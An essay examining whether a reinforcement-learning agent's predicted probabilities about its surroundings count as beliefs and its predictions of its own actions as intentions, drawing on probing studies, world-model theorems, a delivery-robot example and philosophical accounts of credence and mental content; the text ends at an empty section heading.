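# Whether a Learned Agent's Predictions Are Beliefs and Its Predictions of Its Own Actions Are Intentions

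## Learned policies and the two proposals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward signal scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Researchers can often obtain from such an agent a probability for a fact about its surroundings, such as "the door is locked", and a probability for its own future action, such as "I will enter the left corridor". Two proposals interpret these probabilities psychologically. The belief reading takes the first kind to be the agent's beliefs about the world, and the intention reading takes the second kind to be its intentions. A person can accept one proposal and reject the other without contradiction, so they need to be assessed separately.

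Several practical questions depend on the answer. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard view among philosophers is that to deceive is to intentionally make another agent believe something false. On this definition, a program without intentions can mislead people, as a broken fuel gauge does, but it cannot deceive them. Criminal law also distinguishes intentional from unintentional acts. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) borrow a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A court that applied this test to a trading algorithm would have to decide whether the algorithm believes anything. Some accounts of moral status also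 rest on similar mental states. If a being has interests because it has desires that can go unsatisfied, then whether a machine has desires bears on its moral status.

### How reward produces a policy

Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, or to probabilities over its possible actions. In most current systems the rule is a neural network with many adjustable weights. At each step, the agent receives an observation and uses the policy to choose an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward. This repeats until the episode ends. The training algorithm changes the weights to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent is rewarded for acting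 well, and no step of the procedure checks whether the network represents anything correctly.

A trajectory is the complete record of an episode, including every state, observation and action. The history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, is the part the agent has observed by time $t$, including its own past actions. Unlike the history, the trajectory also includes the future and whatever the agent could not see.

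The second gap is partial observation. A single observation does not determine which state the environment is in, so the best action can depend on everything that came before. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) uses a common example, the T-maze. The agent starts at one end of a long corridor, and only its first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. At the crossroads, the two possible mazes look alike, so an agent that reacts only to its current observation can do no better than guess.

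In control theory, "belief" is a technical term for the ideal summary of a history, which is the probability of each possible state given that history, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. Suppose the sign in the T-maze points the wrong way one time in five. An agent that starts with even odds and sees "up" should give "up" a probability of 0.8, and should still give it 0.8 fifty cells later. A second, independent sign that agrees with the first would raise this to $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2)$, or about 0.94. Anyone with a correct model of the maze could calculate these probabilities from the history, whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to them. Exact calculation takes too much computation in most environments. As *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, designers instead let the network compress its history into a learned vector, and training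 determines what that vector contains.

### Why reward alone can leave knowledge behind

Ashton and Franklin describe a finished "model-free" agent, one that neither learns nor receives a separate model of its environment, as simply looking up an action for its situation. Experiments by Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that this lookup can depend on a lot of information stored in such a vector. They trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from each step to the next, to estimate how much future reward each action would bring. During training, they measured the mutual information between the internal state and the correct belief, which is roughly how many bits an ideal reader of one would learn about the other. In a T-maze with a fifty-cell corridor, the maximum possible was about 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 bits earned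 the maximum reward. Only one of those bits concerns where the treasure is, since there are two layouts, but a network cannot earn the maximum reward without it. The rest concern how far along the corridor the agent is.

The same researchers then added hidden variables that drifted at random and were irrelevant to reward. Over training, the networks' information about these variables fell while their information about the maze rose. So training for reward appears to preserve information that helps the agent earn reward and discard other information. But mutual information shows only that the internal state and the belief vary together, however complicated the relation. It doesn't show whether the agent's choices depend on the information.

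There are also proofs that competence of a certain breadth requires something like this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that see the full state of their environment and can pursue many different goals on request. The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. Ask the agent to bring it about either that the gate opens at most $k$ times in a series of presses, or that it opens more than $k$ times, and see which goal it takes up. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the value of $k$ at which its choice flips gives an estimate of the probability. If the true probability is $P$, the error of the estimate is at most

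$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the longest chain of sub-goals the agent can handle and $\delta$ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a gate that opens half the time, perfect performance on chains of up to 51 sub-goals pins the probability down to within 0.1. A failure rate of one half loosens that only to about 0.14. For an agent that is competent only at goals it can reach in a single step, the guarantee vanishes: Richens and colleagues proved that its policy need not constrain the probabilities at all.

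Their theorem assumes full observation, which excludes the T-maze and most real situations. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended the argument to partial observation, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it in the same direction. Nayebi showed that an agent with good average performance on a range of prediction tasks must keep a memory that separates histories with different futures, provided the tasks test the difference. If the tasks never test it, the agent can treat those histories as the same.

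These theorems concern what one can work out from a policy, and they do not show that anything inside the network represents it. A policy may be enough to work out the chance that a gate will open even if no part of the network represents that chance, just as a tax bill may be enough to work out a salary that it does not list.

### Where a predicted distribution comes from

To study an agent's predictions, researchers must specify what is being predicted. They do this with a concept, which is a function that gives each trajectory, at each moment, a value a human can understand, such as "the door is locked". A predicted distribution is a set of probabilities for the possible values of a concept. It can come from three sources, which differ in how much of the predicting the agent itself does.

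The most direct method is a prediction head, an extra output of the agent's own network that its designers train to predict the concept. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, describes a policy with several such heads. Some predict whether the attempt will succeed and how complete it is, and others predict what the scene will look like 30 frames later. During training, the heads' errors also update the shared network, with a small weight, so learning to predict changes the network that chooses the robot's movements.

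A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict the concept from the recorded internal activity of an agent whose own training is over. Training the probe does not change the agent. (*Learning to Fold* calls some of its heads "probes", but training them alters the network, so they count as heads here.) Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed an agent that had learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The correct answers are known only after the episode ends, but the probes predicted them far better than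 similar classifiers that were given only the board.

That comparison matters more than it may seem to, because Sokoban involves no chance and the agent sees the whole board, so the board and the policy together almost entirely determine what will happen. In a sense, the information about the future was available from the start. Probing showed that the network had already done much of the computation needed to extract it, and held the result in a form that a very simple classifier could read. The smallest probes had 160 parameters each, so they had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves.

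The remaining source is an observer's inference from behaviour. Without inspecting the network, the observer watches what the agent does, supposes that some model of the world guides it, and works out what that model would have to be like. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define an AI's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model, for instance that it is 80 per cent confident that a certain decision will lead to a certain event. This model is a mathematical representation of the agent's decision-making and, they note, implies nothing about its actual architecture. The observer can also be a machine. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that predicts another agent's goals from its trajectory, using an explicit layer for that agent's desires and beliefs.

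An agent's behaviour often isn't enough to determine what it predicts. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system whose record fits two different internal models equally well. If a second drug then controls the patients' blood pressure, the two models imply different treatments. An observer who reports a single probability in such a case has added an assumption of their own. Probes raise a milder version of this problem, because the researcher supplies the classifier. Both readings refer to *the agent's* predicted distribution, so they need some argument that the distribution is the agent's.

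### The two readings and direction of fit

A man asked whether he locked his front door this morning may say he is 90% sure that he did. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence. According to the belief reading, a household robot whose predicted distribution gives 0.9 to "the front door is locked" also has a credence of 0.9 that the door is locked.

Suppose the man says that he will stop for bread on the way home. He has told his listener both something about the future and what he intends. On the intention reading, the robot's 0.9 for "I will go to the kitchen" is also an intention. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) makes a related proposal, which defines a reinforcement learning agent's intention through the outcomes the agent implicitly expects. The intention reading discussed here concerns the agent's own later actions, so it applies to concepts whose value only the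 rest of the trajectory determines.

The man's belief that the door is locked and his intention to buy bread differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while an intention should make the world match it. If the door turns out to be unlocked, his belief was wrong and he ought to change it. If he walks past the bakery, he ought to turn back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true or false, from desires, which are satisfied or unsatisfied. Intentions are like desires in this respect.

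The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. But if a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, 1998).

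A sentence about one's own future can express either a prediction or an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) discusses Anscombe's example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who supports this with "I've failed every other one in this class" is making a prediction and offering evidence for it. If the student instead says they want to annoy their parents, they are expressing an intention and giving a reason for acting. Both students use the same words and would presumably assign the same probability to failing.

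Researchers train a probe for "I will enter the left corridor" just as they train one for "the door is locked". They let the agent run, record what happened, and adjust the classifier until its outputs fit the record, as a detective following a shopper corrects his list to match what the shopper buys. This leaves open whether anything in the agent guides its actions the way the shopper's own list guides the purchases. The probe could output 0.9 in either case.

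## Concepts whose value depends on the future

A robot may be unable to see whether the front door is locked, but the door is already either locked or unlocked. Whether the robot will enter the left corridor depends on what it does next. A definition of "concept" that covers both cases has to refer to the whole episode.

A concept is a function $c(\tau, t)$ of a complete trajectory $\tau$ and a moment $t$. Researchers often define concepts more narrowly. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a concept as a function of the environment's present state, so the same state always gets the same value. This works for "the door is locked" but not for "the robot will open the door", since a robot starting from the same state may open the door on one occasion and leave it shut on another. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) points out that some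 concepts, such as "rotate wrist", make sense only over a series of states and actions.

A concept is post-hoc if its value at time $t$ depends on later states or actions, so that two trajectories can match up to $t$ and still get different values. In contrast, the present state alone determines whether "the door is locked" is true, so any two trajectories in the same state at $t$ get the same value. "The robot has been in the kitchen today" depends on the past, so its value can differ between two such trajectories, but not between two that match up to $t$.

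A post-hoc concept need not involve the agent. "It will rain tonight" is post-hoc, and a probability for it is an ordinary forecast, which the belief reading covers. An own-action concept is a post-hoc concept about what the agent will do. In the strictest sense, its value depends only on the agent's actions from $t$ onwards, but few everyday descriptions of actions meet that condition. For example, whether a robot enters a corridor also depends on whether someone shuts the fire door first.

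Two probability distributions matter here. One is the predicted distribution, written $q(c = v \mid h_t)$. The other is the true distribution under the policy $\pi$:

$$p_\pi(c = v \mid h_t) = \sum_{\tau \,:\, c(\tau,t) = v} P_\pi(\tau \mid h_t).$$

This is how often the concept would have the value $v$ if the agent reached the same history many times and went on following $\pi$. The two readings then become definitions:

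- On the belief reading, if $c$ is a fact about the world that does not depend on what the agent does next, the agent believes that $c = v$ to degree $q(c = v \mid h_t)$.
- On the intention reading, if $c$ is an own-action concept, the agent intends that $c = v$ to degree $q(c = v \mid h_t)$.

The true distribution appears in neither definition, so an agent can have an inaccurate belief, or an intention that it will not carry out.

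### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where two corridors lead to the same office. Under its policy, it goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. On 30% of days, an obstruction that the robot cannot see from the junction blocks the left corridor. If the robot runs into it, the delivery fails. The right corridor is always open, so the robot's chance of delivering its parcel is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$. Now suppose its designers retrain it to always go right.

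| Concept | Original robot | Robot that always goes right | What the probability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The left corridor is blocked" | 0.3 | 0.3 | the building |
| "I will enter the left corridor" | 0.8 | 0 | the policy |
| "I will deliver the parcel" | 0.76 | 1 | both |

If the robot's predictions are accurate, 0.3 counts as a belief under the belief reading and 0.8 as an intention under the intention reading. The 0.76 is a mixture of the two, and neither definition covers it.

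Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a formula that shows why the numbers behave differently. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t p(o_t \mid s_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $p(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state, $p(o_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of an observation in a given state, and $T$ is the probability that an action leads to a given next state. Only the factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ come from the policy. As Levine notes, the correct belief about a hidden state does not depend on the policy, because the history already includes the agent's actions. The robot chose its corridor using only what it had observed, so its choice is not evidence about whether the left corridor is blocked.

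There is some reason to doubt that 0.8 is an intention. An accurate predicted distribution for the very next action is the policy's output. If the robot chooses by drawing a random number, it has not settled on either corridor before the draw. Someone who picks their route by rolling a die may have a high chance of going left, but before the roll they intend only to follow the result. Alternatively, the robot's network may settle on a corridor well before the junction, with the left one chosen on 80% of days. Then 0.8 is an average over days, and someone who could read the network on a particular day would give a probability of going left close to 0 or 1.

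The three numbers in the example are consistent because they come from one distribution over trajectories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a person's beliefs this way, giving every possible trajectory a probability based on what the person has observed. Separately trained probes may be inconsistent. If one probe outputs 0.8 for "I will enter the left corridor" and another outputs 0.3 for "the left corridor is blocked", the probability of delivery must be between 0.7 and 0.9, however the two events are related, but a third probe trained to predict delivery could still output 0.95. Researchers sometimes impose consistency on the outputs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trains separate probes for an agent's position, whether it holds a key and whether a door is open, then combines their outputs and rescales them so that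 impossible combinations get zero probability.

### Measures of intention that mix in the world

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of intention that would give the robot's intention to deliver a strength of 0.76. The method works without access to an agent's network or rewards. It sorts the agent's situations into a manageable number of described states and counts how often each action and each next state follows. An observer then proposes a desire, such as delivering soup in the cooking game Overcooked. The strength of the agent's intention is the probability that it will fulfil the desire from its current state, summed over every path that leads there. The observer also chooses a commitment threshold, below which they disregard the intention, so the delivery robot counts as intending to deliver its parcel at a threshold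 of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues justify the mixture by saying that an intention exists if the agent can fulfil the desire and commits to doing so, and that observed behaviour captures both. The mixture is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the robot. But if the building's staff permanently clear the left corridor, the robot's "intention" rises from 0.76 to 1 although nothing in the robot has changed. A courier's intention to deliver a parcel doesn't get stronger because someone moves a trolley the courier never knew about. The formula also sets no limit on how long fulfilment takes, so an agent wandering at random could score highly for anything it would eventually run into, but their algorithm discards very improbable paths, which would remove much of this effect.

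*What Did You Think Would Happen?* uses a single object for both belief and intention. During training, the agent learns a "belief map" of the future states it expects to visit, with later visits counting for less, and the paper presents this map as an account of what the agent intends. The delivery robot's map would include the office and the obstruction it has a 24% chance of running into, but wouldn't mark which one is the goal. The paper also proves that researchers cannot in general work out such a map afterwards from an agent's estimates of future reward. For example, an expected reward of 0.76 could come from a 76% chance of delivering a parcel worth 1, or from the certainty of delivering one worth 0.76.

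Some theories represent goals as probabilities but keep them separate from predictions. Levine describes active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent has a goal distribution over the observations it would like to receive and a different distribution over the futures it expects. The robot could expect to deliver with probability 0.76 while its goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on delivering. If that is the right way to represent a goal, then anyone who adopts the intention reading is looking for intentions in the wrong distribution.

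Designers can also separate belief from intention through instructions. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a language model playing a text-based game writes a "belief state" that may contain only what it has observed or can infer from past observations. The instructions ban plans, intentions and phrases such as "I will". The model could therefore write "the left corridor is probably open" but not "I will probably deliver the parcel", even though delivery is uncertain partly because the corridor might be closed.

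### Retraining changes the correct answer

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict own-action concepts in a Sokoban-playing agent, and they define these concepts formally in their appendix. A concept's value for a square depends on the current board, the boards the agent has already seen in that episode, and the agent's parameters (the weights of its network). Concepts are usually defined as depending only on the state, which Bush and colleagues consider too restrictive for reinforcement learning because an agent's actions influence the states it will later meet. One of their examples is "a Sokoban board that will be solved within five moves". Whether a given board fits this description can depend on how skilled the agent is.

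Retraining the agent can therefore change which label is correct. For this reason, studying the agent at different points in its training required running each version for 1,000 new episodes to train the probes and 500 to test them.

Their definition works because Sokoban and the trained agent are both deterministic. But the delivery robot goes left on some days and right on others with the same parameters and history. The parameters and history determine the true distribution $p_\pi$, but the concept's value depends on which trajectory occurs, so the more general definition refers to the trajectory.

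Facts about the present can also depend on a policy, if that policy helped to create them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for a board game in which players hide the types of their pieces. A "belief network" predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces, which are facts about the present. But the designers trained the network on self-play games, in which the opponent followed Ataraxos's policy. If they retrained Ataraxos to arrange its pieces differently, the correct probabilities for self-play games would change. People arrange their pieces differently from Ataraxos, so the designers randomly disabled parts of the network during training to help it cope with human opponents. This is compatible with Levine's point about the delivery robot, because an opponent's habits are part of the world that the agent has to model,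 even when the opponent is a copy of the agent.

### Labelling the future

The simplest way to label a post-hoc concept is to wait and see what happens. Bush and colleagues ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled each of about 106,600 steps by what happened later in the same episode. The wait is short because a Sokoban episode lasts at most about 120 steps.

Waiting is less practical when an episode is long. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, learned from slices of play lasting 34 seconds, or 256 steps, while a full game lasted 40 minutes on average. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, therefore used bootstrapping, in which the predictor's own current output stands in for the part of the future that nobody has seen yet. For events such as the destruction of a tower, they calculated the labels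 backwards from the end of each slice:

$$y(t) = \max\big(\gamma\, y(t+1),\; x(t)\big).$$

Here $x(t)$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, $y(t)$ is the label, and $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. An event on the next frame gives a label of 1, and each step further back multiplies the label by $\gamma$, so 100 steps earlier it is about 0.89. If the event does not happen within the slice and the predictor outputs 0.6 at its end, the label at the start is $0.6 \times \gamma^{256}$, or about 0.45. Because this second label comes partly from the predictor's own output, any error in that output passes back into earlier labels until slices in which the event occurs correct it.

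A predictor trained on these labels learns their average, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^K]$, where $K$ is the number of further steps before the event and an event that never happens counts as 0. This average combines how likely the event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.5 can mean an even chance that the event happens on the next frame, a 75% chance that it happens in about 365 steps, or certainty that it happens in about 624 steps (83 seconds). As Raiman and colleagues note, an output near zero can mean that the event is unlikely or only that it is far off.

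A discounted output can't be read directly as a degree of belief or a strength of intention, because it is lower when the event is further away. An agent can be certain that a gate will open in 83 seconds, and a person can firmly intend to retire next year. If researchers read a robot's intention to enter a corridor from a discounted output, the intention would seem to grow as the robot approached, even though what it was going to do had not changed. One remedy is to leave out the discount, as Raiman and colleagues did when they predicted whether OpenAI Five would win. Another is to predict whether the event will happen within a fixed period, such as the next minute, which gives an ordinary probability. Bush and colleagues' labels contain no discount, but they ignore timing, so a square gets the same label whether the agent will next step onto it in two moves or in ninety.

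### Predictions that assume a policy

Discounted predictions of this kind are a case of the general value function, which many researchers use to represent an agent's knowledge. As *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) defines it, a general value function has three ingredients: a signal $C$ to add up, called the cumulant, a discount $\gamma$, and a policy $\pi$. Its value in a state $s$ is

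$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \cdots \mid S_t = s\big].$$

The cumulant can be any signal, such as a reading from a robot's light sensor. If it is the reward, the prediction is the usual estimate of future reward. The discount can also vary over time. If the cumulant is 1 when a tower falls and the discount drops to zero at that point, the result is the quantity Raiman and colleagues' predictor learned.

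An agent can learn predictions about policies it is not following. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) describes an architecture called Horde, in which a robot learns predictions about many policies in parallel while following a single policy. The delivery robot could learn that it would deliver with probability 0.7 if it always went left and with probability 1 if it always went right. Since it goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, its overall probability of delivering is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.76$. This number combines the predictions for each route, which remain correct however the robot is disposed to choose, with the probabilities of choosing each route. The predictions for each route are good candidates for beliefs, which leaves only the 0.8 and the 0.2 as candidates for intentions.

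*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Most world models let a policy query the predicted outcomes of several candidate actions. The proposed model also lets it query the present state, and the paper uses "belief" only for the answer to that query, as control theory does.

General value functions can even express facts about the present as predictions. According to *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019), researchers in this tradition describe everything an agent knows in terms of sensation, behaviour and time, including whether there is an obstacle to its left. "The left corridor is blocked" might be restated as "if I drove down the left corridor, my bumper would register a collision". The two statements are close but not equivalent, because someone might clear the corridor before the robot got there.

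### Whether the agent needs the concept

So far the researcher has been free to choose any concept, which makes beliefs very easy to attribute. Suppose cleaning trolleys block the left corridor on 20% of days and boxes block it on another 10%, but nothing in the robot's training or sensors has ever distinguished a trolley from a box. A probe for "a trolley is blocking the left corridor" would still learn to output 0.2, the frequency in the probe's training data, and would be correct on average. According to the belief reading defined above, the robot would then have a credence of 0.2 that a trolley is blocking the corridor.

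Many researchers supply the concepts so that people can understand the agent. Das and colleagues require concepts to be grounded in human knowledge of the task, so in chess "capturing a queen" qualifies but "higher Q-value" (the agent's own estimate of future reward) does not. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a human expert provides the correct values of concepts such as the other team's strategy. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies the approach to intentions. A network takes another agent's behavior as input and assigns a probability to each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. It is trained on labels from the game environment. Because the game records only positions and events, these labels are at best a substitute for the intention itself.

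Designers can build the concept into the agent, but the agent may not use it. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy network with a part reserved for beliefs, such as whether a door is locked. The designers train this part on the correct answers. Other information reaches the policy through a separate channel, which they train to share as little information as possible with the beliefs. Otherwise, the policy might rely on that channel and ignore the beliefs. The agents in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) learned to report where they took objects to be, but these reports didn't affect their actions.

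Researchers can also let training form the concepts and name them afterwards. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), agents in a team combat game learned a set of internal slots without labels. The researchers named the slots after the observations they helped to reconstruct, such as a particular enemy or a teammate. When they forced individual slots on or off during play, the effects differed greatly between slots. Tests like this can show that an agent uses a slot, but the name is still the researchers' interpretation. Some of what an agent represents may have no human name. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses "machine concept" for any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". Levine asks whether two models that predict equally well must have variables that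 translate into each other, and describes early mathematical work on when they do.

An agent probably doesn't need a concept in the full human sense to have a belief about it. A dog can expect dinner at half past five without understanding clock time. But something in the agent should distinguish the cases that the concept distinguishes. The choice of concept can matter even when two concepts describe the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues' probes predicted the Sokoban agent's path well square by square, but did much worse at predicting which action it would take a given number of steps ahead. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* suggests where to expect such distinctions. Its method groups states together only if each available action is about equally good in all of them. By that standard, the delivery robot has a reason to distinguish a blocked corridor from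 an open one, but not trolleys from boxes.

Even the robot's 0.3 for "the left corridor is blocked" could come from the probe. The robot can't see the obstruction from the junction, so a probe trained there would output about 0.3 every day, even if the robot had learned nothing about how often the corridor is blocked. To find out, researchers could make the right corridor a little longer and train a second robot in a building where the left one is blocked on 60% of days. If training has taught the robots how often the left corridor is blocked, the second robot should be more willing than the first to take the right one.

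## What a predicted probability must do to be a belief

The main argument for the belief reading has three premises:

1. Beliefs come in degrees, and the degrees behave like probabilities.
2. An internal state is a degree of belief if it responds to evidence, can be mistaken, and guides action together with what the agent wants.
3. Some predicted distributions in trained agents do all of this.

If all three are true, some trained agents have beliefs, in a sense that requires neither language nor consciousness. Philosophers disputed the first two long before anyone applied them to trained networks.

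### Bets and coherence

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the classic defence of the first premise in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He measured the degree of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. *The Next Swan* recounts his example of a traveller at a crossroads who is fairly sure which road is right and has to decide how far to go out of his way to check. Suppose the right road is worth 10 more to him than the wrong one, and checking always gives the right answer. If his credence in his preferred road is $p$, checking gains him $10(1-p)$ on average. If the longest detour he will accept reduces the value of his trip by 1, then $10(1-p) = 1$, and his credence is 0.9.

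Bets make the measurement simpler. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in A should be willing to pay up to 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. If they also have a credence of 0.5 in not-A, they should be willing to pay up to 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if A is false. Buying both bets at those prices takes 1.10, and exactly one of them will pay out, so the person loses 0.10 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two credences add up to less than 1, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by buying both bets from the person instead. Philosophers usually conclude that credences should obey the rules of probability, which require the credences in A and not-A to add up to 1.

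According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book argument only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show. A person can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and losing money is a practical failure that may not reveal a flaw in the beliefs behind the bets. Real people's degrees of belief also sometimes break the rules of probability. The first premise is therefore safest when read as the claim that degrees of belief behave roughly like probabilities, and would do so exactly in an ideally rational agent.

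Separately trained probes can be incoherent in the same way, giving 0.6 to "the left corridor is blocked" and 0.5 to "the left corridor is clear". Because probes don't place bets, the mismatch harms the robot only if the robot acts on both numbers. The Dutch book argument therefore applies only once there is some reason to think the robot acts on both.

### Confidence and outright belief

People usually describe beliefs without giving a number, as in "she believes the door is locked." The philosopher Richard Foley proposed that to believe something is just to be sufficiently confident of it. It follows that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. Foley called this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* reports little agreement about how much confidence is sufficient, except that the threshold lies somewhere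 between 0.5 and 1.

The lottery paradox shows the problem with treating any probability above a threshold as a belief. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. If the threshold is 0.99, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If it is also rational to believe the conjunction of one's rational beliefs, then it is rational to believe that all the tickets will lose, even though everyone knows that one will win.

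A common response is to deny that someone who believes each of several claims must also believe their conjunction. Twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, have only about a 0.28 chance of all being true, so it seems reasonable to believe each one without believing that all are true. This resolves the lottery paradox, but as Silva explains, the Lockean thesis also has trouble with merely statistical evidence. Many philosophers think that someone who knows only the odds shouldn't believe outright that their ticket has lost, but may believe it after reading the result in a newspaper, even though newspapers sometimes make mistakes. A trained predictor's evidence is often merely statistical. For example, a robot has only the odds if it gives 0.97 to "the right corridor is open" just because the corridor has been open on 97% of past days.

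Some philosophers conclude that belief and credence are different attitudes with different roles. Suppose a security robot has the information that exactly one of 1,000 doors is unlocked. If it treated a probability of 0.999 as settling that a door is locked, it would check none and miss the unlocked one. A robot that kept the probabilities could weigh the effort of checking each door against the harm a burglary would do, and it might do its job very well without ever believing anything outright.

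The belief reading attributes credences, so this does not refute it. But anyone who reads 0.999 from a network and reports that "the agent believes the door is locked" needs the Lockean thesis, or something like it, to justify the move from credence to belief.

### Getting the world wrong

The second premise requires that a belief can be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers think that all genuine representation requires this. A state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true when the day is sunny and false when it isn't. Correlation alone doesn't determine when a state is false. If an internal state occurs on most sunny days and some cloudy ones, it correlates imperfectly with sunshine but perfectly with the full range of conditions in which it occurs, and correlation alone doesn't establish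 that the state represents sunshine rather than those conditions.

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to supply what is missing with the idea of a function. As Feser (2010) recounts, people take a doorbell's ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, even when the bell is malfunctioning, because the bell's function is to indicate that. The bell's users gave it this function, but Dretske thought that evolution and learning could create functions without anyone's help. In Stephen Stich's summary, an internal state at first only indicates some condition. Conditioning then links the state to a movement because the state indicates that condition. From then on, indicating the condition is the state's function, and the state is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

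Reward training seems able to produce this. Suppose some pattern of activity in a robot's network tends to occur when the floor is wet, and at first has no effect. The robot slips several times and loses reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights until the pattern slows the wheels. If glare from a window later produces the pattern on a dry floor, the robot slows down and, on Dretske's account, has made a mistake about the floor. A probe trained on the same network is more like the doorbell because its function comes from the researchers, and it can be wrong even when the robot is not.

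But suppose the pattern occurs on a dry, newly polished floor. The robot has made a mistake if the pattern's function is to indicate wet floors, but is right if its function is to indicate slippery ones. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought it pointed towards a better theory. Ruth Millikan instead looks at whatever uses the signal. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates her approach with vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the listeners' response to it helps them survive, so the first means a leopard, the second an eagle and the third a snake.

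By this standard, the robot's pattern represents slipperiness, because slowing down is the right response to any slippery floor, whatever the cause. This implies that the label "wet floor" is too specific, as "trolley" would be for a robot that cannot tell trolleys from boxes. The approach suits trained agents, in which the policy is the part that uses the state.

Degrees of belief complicate the idea of a mistake. If a robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to "the left corridor is blocked" and the corridor turns out to be blocked, that doesn't show the 0.3 was wrong. We can still score the prediction against what happened or compare it with the probability that the robot's history supports, but these two tests can disagree. A robot that assigns 0.9 when its history supports only 0.3 has made a mistake, even if the corridor is blocked that day and the 0.9 scores well.

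### States below the level of belief

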